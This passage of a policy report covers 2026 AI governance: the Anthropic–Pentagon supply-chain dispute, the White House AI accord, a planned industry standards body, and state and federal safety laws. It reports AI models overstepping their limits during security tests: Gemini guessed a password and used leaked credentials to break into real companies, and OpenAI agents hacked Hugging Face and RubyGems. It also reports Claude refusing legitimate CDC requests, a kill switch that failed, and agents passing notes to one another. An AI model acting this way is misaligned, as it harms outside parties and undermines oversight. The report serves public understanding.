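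In March 2025, Musk merged xAI with his social network X, and in February 2026 his rocket company, SpaceX, acquired the combined business. SpaceX's management now makes decisions about xAI's models, under the authority of SpaceX's directors. Musk has long controlled most of SpaceX's votes, so its directors are in much the same position as Meta's. They also oversee the company's rocket and satellite businesses, which leaves them less time to review an AI model's test results.

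The remaining checks on xAI come mostly from outside. California's AI safety law applies to frontier developers regardless of who owns them. In May 2026, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their new models before public release, as Pan reports in *Criminal Hackers Used AI to Find, Weaponize Software Flaw, Google Says*. Such evaluations can inform officials but don't give them the power to stop a release. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to Fortune (2026), which is a concern because the programme depends on the government's continued interest.

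In September, Musk publicly agreed with Amodei's call to pace frontier AI development. He was one of the few people who could have slowed a frontier developer that day without anyone else's approval.

### Who disclosed what, and when

In 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google broke into outside companies during security tests. The testing firm Irregular worked with all four developers, and eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* describes the incidents as partly a supply-chain problem. Mistakes in test environments involving Irregular gave Anthropic's, Meta's and Google's models unintended internet access. This was a common-cause failure because the developers relied on the same contractor to keep their tests isolated.

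| Developer | Break-ins during tests | Developer learned of them | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (Hugging Face) | 11–13 July | 20 July | 21 July |
| Anthropic | From April | By 27 July | 30 July |
| Meta | Date unclear | Date unclear | Around the same time as Anthropic |
| Google | May | Late July | September |

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 test runs, Fortune (2026) reports, and the review uncovered Anthropic's own incidents. Anthropic notified Irregular and the affected companies on 27 July and told the public on 30 July, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had entered one outside company's systems.

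In one of Google's incidents, its Gemini model was supposed to retrieve information from a fictional company with the same name as a real one. Gemini guessed a password and got into the real company's service. In two other runs, it found login details in public repositories and used them to enter other companies' systems. Google said Gemini stopped each time once it identified the company as real.

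Gulf News's *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Irregular told Google about the break-ins in late July. That was about two months after they happened, so anyone who approved a Gemini release in the meantime did so without knowing about them. Google waited at least seven more weeks to confirm the incidents publicly, and did so only after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. It had informed the affected companies and federal authorities.

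Google did not think the incidents warranted public disclosure because they had caused no harm, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. It did not regard them as misalignment because the model had stopped itself. If Google's account is accurate, that is an important difference from the Hugging Face attack. Google compared the episode to a bug bounty, but in a bug bounty companies invite researchers to look for weaknesses, and these three companies had not invited anyone. Google said the version of Gemini involved was not the latest but did not name it, so customers on older versions could not tell whether they were using it.

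xAI is not known to have had a comparable incident. That could mean that its tests were better isolated, that it ran fewer of them, or that nobody has looked.

Five companies are far too few to show that special structures made OpenAI and Anthropic more open than Google, and these incidents differed in other ways. Hugging Face had already announced an attack by an unknown party, so OpenAI could not expect its own part to stay secret for long. Anthropic, which has built much of its reputation on safety, disclosed its incidents after OpenAI had received the worst publicity. Google's victims seem not to have noticed the incidents.

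The pattern is also inconsistent. OpenAI's agents also hacked RubyGems, a software-sharing service, in May, and Engadget reports that OpenAI revealed this only after disclosing the Hugging Face attack. Meta, where one man can outvote all the other shareholders, disclosed its incident well before Google did.

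## Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also try to limit a government by refusing to supply a model for certain purposes, as Anthropic did in the winter of 2025–26. The US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, responded by designating the company a supply chain risk, meaning a supplier that endangers government systems. It issued two designations, each under a different law. One federal court has struck down the first, and another has upheld the second.

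### Two exceptions to "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude, Anthropic's family of models, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version, Claude Gov, on looser terms than ordinary customers get. By January 2026 those terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon does not seem to have objected at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

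In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and permit "all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered a similar clause into all the department's contracts for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two.

Dario Amodei explained Anthropic's two objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon. He argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address", and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, given the harm a mistake could do. The objection to autonomous weapons would lapse if models improved, but the objection to surveillance would probably grow stronger. Amodei also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

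Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence, and compel Anthropic to provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats were hard to reconcile, since one implied that Anthropic was a danger and the other that it was indispensable. On 26 February Amodei announced that the company "cannot in good conscience" accept.

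### The orders of 27 February

More than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. He allowed a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon, called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened it with civil and criminal consequences if it didn't help with the transition.

Just over an hour later, Hegseth directed his department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and announced that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military could do any business with it. Read literally, the ban applied even to a company that sells boots to the army and uses Claude to answer customer emails.

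The formal letters, which reached Anthropic on 4 March, were narrower. *Anthropic says the Pentagon's supply chain risk label will have less business* (Gold, 2026) reported Amodei's view that the letters restricted the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. Microsoft's lawyers also concluded that Microsoft could keep offering Claude to customers other than the Pentagon.

Meanwhile, the Pentagon was still negotiating. On 2 March Michael wrote a memorandum calling Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March he emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The next day he announced that there was no active negotiation.

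### Two laws and two courts

Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts on 9 March because the laws behind them require different routes.

Congress passed the older law, 10 U.S.C. § 3252, at a time when it worried that globalised supply chains exposed the Pentagon's networks to attack. The law lets the secretary exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems only if there is a risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Anthropic challenged its designation under this law, along with the orders of 27 February, before Judge Rita Lin in a federal district court in California.

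The newer law is the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). Its definition of supply chain risk does not require the supplier to be an adversary, and its list of harmful acts ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of the older law's "otherwise subvert". *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that an excluded company has 60 days to petition the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit).

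Lin blocked the measures before her on 26 March, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the FASCSA designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war (the United States was by then fighting Iran).

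### Judge Lin's judgment

On 27 August Lin granted Anthropic summary judgment, a ruling that a court can make without a trial when the essential facts are not in dispute. According to Mondaq's summary, Anthropic won on four of its five claims. It lost only on the claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

Lin held that § 3252 covers covert acts such as planting malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on a contract term. The government's case relied entirely on Michael's four-page memorandum, which claimed that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Undisputed evidence showed that Anthropic cannot access a model once the Pentagon has installed it, and the government dropped the claim.

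It argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version. Lin answered that many suppliers could try that, and that the Pentagon tests each new model and decides whether to install it. Tests can miss a lot, as OpenAI found with its own models in 2026, but that is a reason to worry about every supplier.

She also found that the Pentagon had skipped safeguards set by Congress and by its own rules. Hegseth had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work, but he asserted that none were available and did not discuss any. The rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. That requirement was a small check inside the government, since it should have left the assessment to someone without a stake in the negotiation. Anthropic had no chance to respond beforehand,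 which Lin held to be a breach of due process, so nobody corrected the mistake about what the company could do to an installed model.

Lin's most far-reaching finding was that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its speech. The orders came the day after Amodei's public refusal. Hegseth attacked the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Michael, in his memorandum, gave Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. Government lawyers conceded that no statute supported Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company. Lin left the Pentagon free to use lawful means to stop buying Claude.

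### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it.

The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Anthropic's rehearing petition quotes the majority as saying that, on this reading, the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon therefore did not have to show malice, only that Anthropic trains the model and can supply new versions.

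Katsas pointed out that Claude had refused some tasks from government users, and that there had been a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation. "Because Anthropic was willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training," he wrote, the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage", as MeriTalk reports.

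He also rejected the constitutional claims. The Pentagon had promptly told Anthropic its decision and let the company respond. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court excused the lack of earlier notice because war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The majority accepted that Anthropic's public statements were protected speech but held that the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing an essential contract term, not for its opinions.

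Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought Congress had passed FASCSA to deal with threats such as sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to cover an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its products. Under the majority's reading, she wrote, a contractor must agree to the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether the ruling would also cover a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without enough protection, or a cloud provider that threatens to cut off service over unpaid bills. The technology industry group CCIA, which had supported Anthropic in court, makes a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

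The wording of the two laws can explain why the courts disagreed about what a supply chain risk is, but not why they disagreed about speech, since both were judging the same dispute. Hegseth's ultimatum was about a contract term, and the designation would presumably not have followed if Anthropic had signed, which supports the majority. But Michael's memorandum complained about the press, which is hard to explain if the press played no part in the designation. The contract dispute probably caused the break, and the public argument probably made the punishment harsher. If so, Lin has the stronger argument on free speech, at least for the sweeping orders of 27 February, though the Pentagon would have been entitled to end the contract.

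### What remains in force

| Activity | Position after both rulings |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon uses Claude in its own systems | The FASCSA designation lets the Pentagon exclude it |
| A contractor uses Claude to perform a Pentagon contract | The contractor may have to report this, and to stop if the Pentagon directs it to |
| A contractor uses Claude for unrelated business | Allowed, though the line between a contract and general office work may be disputed |
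| A civilian agency uses Claude | Trump's order no longer prevents it, but the agency may choose another supplier |

Neither dispute is necessarily over. The government appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

In Washington, Anthropic asked on 13 October for a rehearing, including by the full court. Former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among the request's supporters (Foretek 2026, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

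Such requests usually fail. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. A dissent and a conflicting judgment in California also help Anthropic's chances. As far as is publicly known, the court had not decided by early December.

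### What a supplier can enforce

Anthropic's two exceptions were promises by the Pentagon, and the company had almost no way to tell whether the Pentagon kept them. According to Lin's order, Anthropic cannot see what the Pentagon asks Claude. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic cannot see the scores, and the monitor cannot block anything. If an agency used Claude to watch thousands of Americans, Anthropic would most likely learn of it from press reports, if at all.

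An Anthropic executive once asked a software company that supports the Pentagon about Claude's use in an operation. Amodei later confirmed to the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use. Asking such a question is about the least a supplier can do to enforce a contract, but Michael cited it as evidence that Anthropic could not be trusted.

A limit trained into the model works even when the supplier cannot see how the model is used, because the model itself refuses prohibited requests. But it can also refuse legitimate ones. In 2025, the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Unlike a public health agency, a military unit under fire cannot wait for a fix.

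The D.C. Circuit also worried most about limits that are trained into a model. Anthropic's lawyers showed that the company could not enforce its terms on a model that was already installed, and Judge Katsas replied, in effect, that it could build those terms into the next model. Every developer can train limits into its models, so his reasoning could apply to any supplier that insists on a limit the Pentagon rejects.

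A supplier can still withhold its next model, which gives it the most leverage when it is ahead of its competitors. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual cybersecurity abilities. Senior White House officials discussed working with the company on it, and according to news reports cited by Lin, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it, less than two months after Trump wrote that the government would never do business with Anthropic again.

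Refusing would have been expensive without Lin's injunction. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in revenue in 2026, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. The dispute did not prevent its share listing in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contracts might have given in before the deadline.

### The companies that took the work

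At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced a deal within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic and took over the work, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic calls Pentagon's supply chain risk label illegal*. Google had signed a contract with the Pentagon by May. Hegseth's January memorandum requires the "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services, so under that policy OpenAI, xAI and Google can sell to the department only by accepting the term that Anthropic refused.

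A company can accept the clause and still add its own protections. OpenAI and the Pentagon reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a memo to his staff. He was writing about a rival that had just won his customer, and he apologised for the memo after it leaked. But if such a layer blocked something lawful, the Pentagon could presumably cite the clause and ask OpenAI to remove the block, and after the D.C. Circuit's ruling OpenAI would have good reason to comply.

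Some OpenAI and Google employees disagreed with their employers and, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit.

Anthropic's refusal therefore kept its own models out of two kinds of work but did not prevent the Pentagon from doing either. Similarly, a developer that pauses alone does not stop others from continuing. If all the leading developers had insisted on the two exceptions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, settle for weaker models or try to use the Defense Production Act.

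### Should a supplier have a say?

In a democracy, elected officials command the armed forces, and legislators and judges set the limits. Voters can remove a president who misuses a weapon, but they cannot remove Anthropic's founders. A Pentagon official told CNN that the military would not let a vendor "insert itself into the chain of command". Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) grants that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that it cannot become embedded in military systems and still keep "a private veto over lawful operations".

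There is also a practical problem, because commanders have to know in advance that a system will do what they ask. Michael says that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders suggested the Pentagon could call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. If so, it was a terrible idea, because nobody should have to phone a supplier during an attack. People who approve of Anthropic's two limits might also feel differently about a supplier that banned the use of its model to defend an ally.

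This argument is very strong against a supplier that interferes during an operation, but weaker against terms stated before signing, since the Pentagon can read them and buy elsewhere. Anthropic says it has never objected to a particular military operation, and Lin found no evidence that it had sought a role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms. The argument justifies ending the contract, but it does little to justify telling every defence contractor to shun the company.

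The opposing argument is that a promise to use AI only within the law protects people only where there is law. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research group Forethought, which studies how society can prepare for advanced AI, points out that only a Pentagon directive governs autonomous weapons in the United States, and that it could be rescinded at any time. The military's use of general-purpose AI has no specific rules. A contract that permits "all lawful uses" therefore leaves the Pentagon to set some of the limits on its own use.

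Forethought also thinks AI will weaken existing checks. Much military and intelligence work is secret, and legislators often lack the access or expertise to follow it. Governments have depended on large numbers of people to carry out orders, and those people can refuse or stall. In 2024, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. An AI system trained to obey whoever controls it would not refuse, which in the worst case could help a leader seize power. The number of analysts available to read what an agency collected used to limit surveillance, and AI removes much of that limit.

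Both arguments can be right. The people who direct armies should be accountable to the public, and the public currently has too little control over what they may do with AI. That lack of control is a reason for somebody to set limits, but a supplier that can't see how its customer uses the model is a poor choice to set them. Forethought agrees that companies are badly placed to police governments, partly because contracts often forbid them to keep any data. Anthropic's refusal is easiest to defend as a stopgap until legislators act.

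### Limits set by law

Forethought would put most of the limits in public law. Its main proposals are:

- Congress could limit how much autonomous force one person may command, require several people to authorise its use, or confine weapons to a set area. It could also close the gap that lets agencies buy from data brokers what they would otherwise need legal authority to collect.
- Developers could train government models to follow the law as well as instructions, or at least to refuse to help overthrow the constitutional order.
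- Agencies could log their use of AI and keep the logs as federal records, with software that reports suspicious activity to a court or a congressional committee.
- Whistleblowers in national security work could get a protected right to talk to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could get more capacity to examine military AI.

Congress passes defense and intelligence bills every year, so supporters would not need a separate AI law. Forethought thinks the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic has made legislators more aware of surveillance and autonomous weapons.

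A limit set by Congress would also avoid the strongest objection to Anthropic's limit, which is that a supplier is overruling elected officials. If the law required a model to refuse certain orders, a supplier that trained it to do so would be obeying those officials, and the Pentagon could hardly call that manipulation. Someone would still have to decide what the model should do when the law is unclear, as it often is in national security. Forethought accepts that some of its rules might slow the military's adoption of AI, and it prefers rules that reduce capability only slightly. The logs seem to offer the best trade-off, because they would not block any use in the field and would give overseers information that no supplier has.

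Forethought suggests that in the meantime, without waiting for Congress, AI researchers could individually pledge not to work on certain uses of AI and enforce the pledge with boycotts. The Pentagon would find this harder to get around than one company's refusal, because the signatories would include researchers at its other suppliers.

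## The White House accord and the laws beside it

Several American states and the European Union have passed laws that limit AI developers, but the US federal government has relied mostly on companies' promises. The most prominent of these promises is an accord that President Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. Trump and the House speaker, Mike Johnson, had called the meeting after OpenAI cancelled the release of its latest model, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026).

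### What the companies signed

The document's full name is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general, and on the same day he ordered federal agencies to adopt it where the law allows. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended but did not sign.

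The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of the text. Each company promised to do four things:

1. Monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that they do not hack into systems "in unintended ways".
2. Empower an internal team to make sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
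3. Work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. Designate an independent committee of the board to oversee the controls, receive reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and ensure that problems are fixed.

The fourth promise is the most useful, because it lets outside auditors go directly to directors. OpenAI staff knew in May 2026 that agents were leaving one another notes, but the directors very probably did not. The first promise also covers training, when a model may already be dangerous but has no customers.

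However, an auditor who checks whether controls operate as intended does not have to judge whether those controls are adequate. A company that decides to review one in every thousand of its agents' actions, and does so reliably, could pass the audit. The board committee has no stated power to halt a training run or a release, so the accord calls for less than OpenAI had already promised California. At Meta, the committee's independence would depend on Zuckerberg, who can elect every director.

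The accord probably has the most effect on companies that had made the fewest commitments before it. OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to embedded evaluators two weeks earlier, whereas Zuckerberg had rejected industry-wide coordination on safety.

The accord sets no penalty for a company that breaks it. It also has no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether the four steps should later become law. A broken promise might still have legal consequences, because the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, can act against companies that mislead the public. But the FTC would have to show that the company had deceived consumers, which is harder than showing that it had no auditor.

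### A standards authority without a government behind it

The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were already planning a permanent organisation for this, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). As far as is publicly known, it had not launched by early December.

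The companies had first wanted the government involved. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) recounts that in July, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-backed standards body and compared it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American stockbrokers. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator but stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang publicly objected to new regulation. It then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first, according to 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (2026), a Chinese account of The Information's report.

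SAFA would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, specify how companies should carry out their voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. Its planners have not decided whether it should test models itself. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already does some testing, but some of the planners doubt it has the resources to keep up.

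The planners have discussed several people for the top posts, though they had not formally approached all of them by late September:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to Trump
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under Joe Biden
- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, a venture capitalist

The possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, and Paul Christiano. METR evaluates models at Anthropic and OpenAI, so Barnes would advise the organisation that certifies METR. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee and would advise on standards for OpenAI. Both are well qualified, and the overlap is mainly a sign that few people are qualified for this work.

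The comparison with FINRA makes SAFA look stronger than it is. A stockbroker who wants to deal with the public generally has to belong to FINRA, so expulsion can put a broker out of business. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, adds that FINRA's self-regulation works only because a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it. A developer that disliked SAFA's standards could presumably leave and carry on as before. Meta and many developers of open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments.

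SAFA could still make restraint easier. A shared rule on when to stop a test, and a shared auditor to check that companies follow it, would give a cautious company some of the assurance about its competitors that OpenAI lacked when it paused. SAFA would work best among companies that already wanted to be careful.

### The FTC and the right to slow down together

Competitors who agree to slow their work risk breaking antitrust law, which generally forbids them to restrict output together. In his September essay, Amodei asked for a narrow exemption so that developers could coordinate on safety. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said he was "deeply suspicious" of AI companies that sought exemptions while lobbying for new regulation, and warned that this could look like "moat digging", Fladgate reports. His concern is reasonable, since standards written by three leading companies could easily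 be hardest on smaller ones.

Austin calls the accord's provision for regular meetings a "soft antitrust waiver". It offers little legal protection, because a president's signature on a voluntary document does not change the law, and state attorneys general and private companies can also bring antitrust cases. The provision covers safety standards and best practices, and an agreement to train more slowly might not count as either.

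Meanwhile, the FTC had opened an inquiry into AI's potential harms to consumers across the industry, including at several companies that signed the accord. Ferguson attended the signing and revealed the inquiry the next morning. Days later, Trump appointed him to the new "Super Intelligence Force", a group of officials who manage the government's relations with AI companies. No enforcement action from the inquiry is publicly known.

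The FTC can properly investigate whether AI products harm people. But Trump had threatened developers with the government's "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow AI development, and an FTC official said of the inquiry that the country had to win the race "absolutely". Austin infers that the administration can tolerate coordination it likes and threaten to prosecute coordination it doesn't. This is an opinion, and there is no public evidence that the FTC has used the inquiry that way. The threat could still discourage companies from jointly pausing development, because each company's lawyers would have to take it seriously.

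### Rules with penalties

The accord looks weaker still beside laws that already apply to its signatories or, in New York's case, soon will.

| Rules | Main duties of the largest developers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody | None | 29 September 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | State attorney general | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 |
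| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation | 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks, secure the model and report serious incidents | European Commission | 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from 2 August 2026 |

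Illinois has a frontier safety law as well, SB 315.

The fines differ greatly. OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion in November 2026, so it takes in $1 million about every ten and a half minutes. Three per cent of that revenue is $1.5 billion, a significant sum even for OpenAI. The Commission can also restrict a model in the EU, or have it withdrawn or recalled. That power makes the Commission a check in the full sense, whereas the two state laws mainly require companies to disclose information and keep their commitments. But the Commission's powers are designed for models that companies offer in Europe, and may not cover a research model that stays inside an American laboratory, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

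California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has been the most active enforcer, but the front page of his November lawsuit against OpenAI cites older, more general laws. Those laws apply to a company's conduct whether or not it had promised to act differently. A claim that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework would have depended on the framework's wording.

### Writing a rule that is hard to break

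Any law that punishes companies for breaking rules they wrote themselves gives them good reason to leave out promises that would benefit the public. Suppose a developer is considering whether to promise that it will stop developing a model with critical capabilities. If it includes the promise in its legal framework and then carries on, the state can fine it, whereas if it leaves the promise out, it can carry on without breaking the framework.

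OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, fits this pattern. Besides the missing promise to stop at the Critical level, Not For Private Gain found three differences from the older Preparedness Framework:

- Under the older framework, OpenAI works with third parties to evaluate models and test safeguards. Under the newer one, it "may solicit and obtain input".
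- The older framework makes the Safety Advisory Group responsible for judging whether a model has crossed a threshold and whether its safeguards are sufficient. The newer one does not.
- The older framework applies to models that OpenAI uses internally. The newer one largely applies to models it releases.

The last difference matters most after the Hugging Face attack. SB 53 requires a developer's framework to address catastrophic risks from internal use, but the developer has a lot of freedom over what to promise.

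The coalition calls the newer document "watered-down". OpenAI could reply that it still has the older framework and that any company words a legal commitment more carefully than a statement of policy. OpenAI did slow Astra's development under that framework, with no fine at stake. A $1 million penalty seems too small to explain the differences by itself, though a finding that OpenAI had broken a safety law would damage its reputation and help anyone suing it. Whatever OpenAI's motive, the law gives other developers the same reason to promise less.

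Legislators could fix this by setting a minimum that every framework must meet, or by judging companies against a public standard instead of their own promises. Either would require officials to decide what counts as safe enough, which SB 53 largely leaves to the companies.

### Bills that would go further

The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July, would set such a standard. Large developers would have to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and submit to independent verification, according to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. The government would license competing verifiers and could revoke the licence of any that did poor work. Developers and verifiers would both be accountable for whether a company had adequately mitigated catastrophic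 risk.

Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". If verifiers compete and developers choose among them, a developer may prefer a lenient one, and officials might discover the leniency only after an accident.

As introduced, the bill would have barred states from adding their own obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised version that would override only weaker state laws, so California could set stricter rules than Congress. A week later the revised bill still had no text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). The original was in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, where Obernolte had hoped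 for a November hearing. If Congress does not pass the bill by early January, it lapses, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

Two other bills would let federal officials stop a model. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a powerful system after a serious incident, and could fine it $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Companies would also have to keep the ability to shut down their systems. This can be hard to do. Fladgate reports that an automated kill switch failed on 20 September and the model ran for more than two hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

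The bill's sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but the bill probably would not have covered the attack. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a test, and the model that did most of the damage was not for sale.

The American AI Security Act would apply earlier, requiring developers to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to certain models before release. Developers could generally release those models only after following the NSA's recommendations. The review would last 30 days and could be extended once by another 30, and a company could release its model if the government missed the deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The act would replace the voluntary approach of Trump's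 executive order of 2 June, which provides for government access to new models for up to 30 days but explicitly rules out mandatory licensing.

California may move faster than Congress. On 18 November it released a report, commissioned by Governor Gavin Newsom, that proposed independent monitors inside laboratories and state powers to order emergency shutdowns and "cap" recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors without human help. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the recommendations with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The cap would apply to work inside a company before any release, and none of the three laws in the table can directly stop that work.

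### When the overseer wants the same thing

Even a government that could stop a model might not want to. Federal officials want American companies to beat China, and the armed forces want the best models. According to *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026), Altman has suggested giving the government a 5 per cent stake in OpenAI through a public fund. The plan is preliminary, and its aim of sharing the profits with the public is attractive. But the stake would be worth about $62 billion at OpenAI's latest valuation of $1.25 trillion, and an official who delayed an important model would reduce the value of public property.

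Nvidia is a recent example of the government weakening a company's internal check. Huang resigned as chief executive on 12 November as the board reportedly prepared to remove him, during a scandal over a relationship that had raised national security concerns. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how he returned 11 days later, after Trump lobbied the directors. OpenAI's board also reversed course in 2023, but under pressure from its staff and Microsoft rather than the president. Nvidia doesn't develop frontier models, and its directors may have had other reasons to take Huang back. Still, a board that expects the president to intervene may hesitate to dismiss a chief executive he likes.

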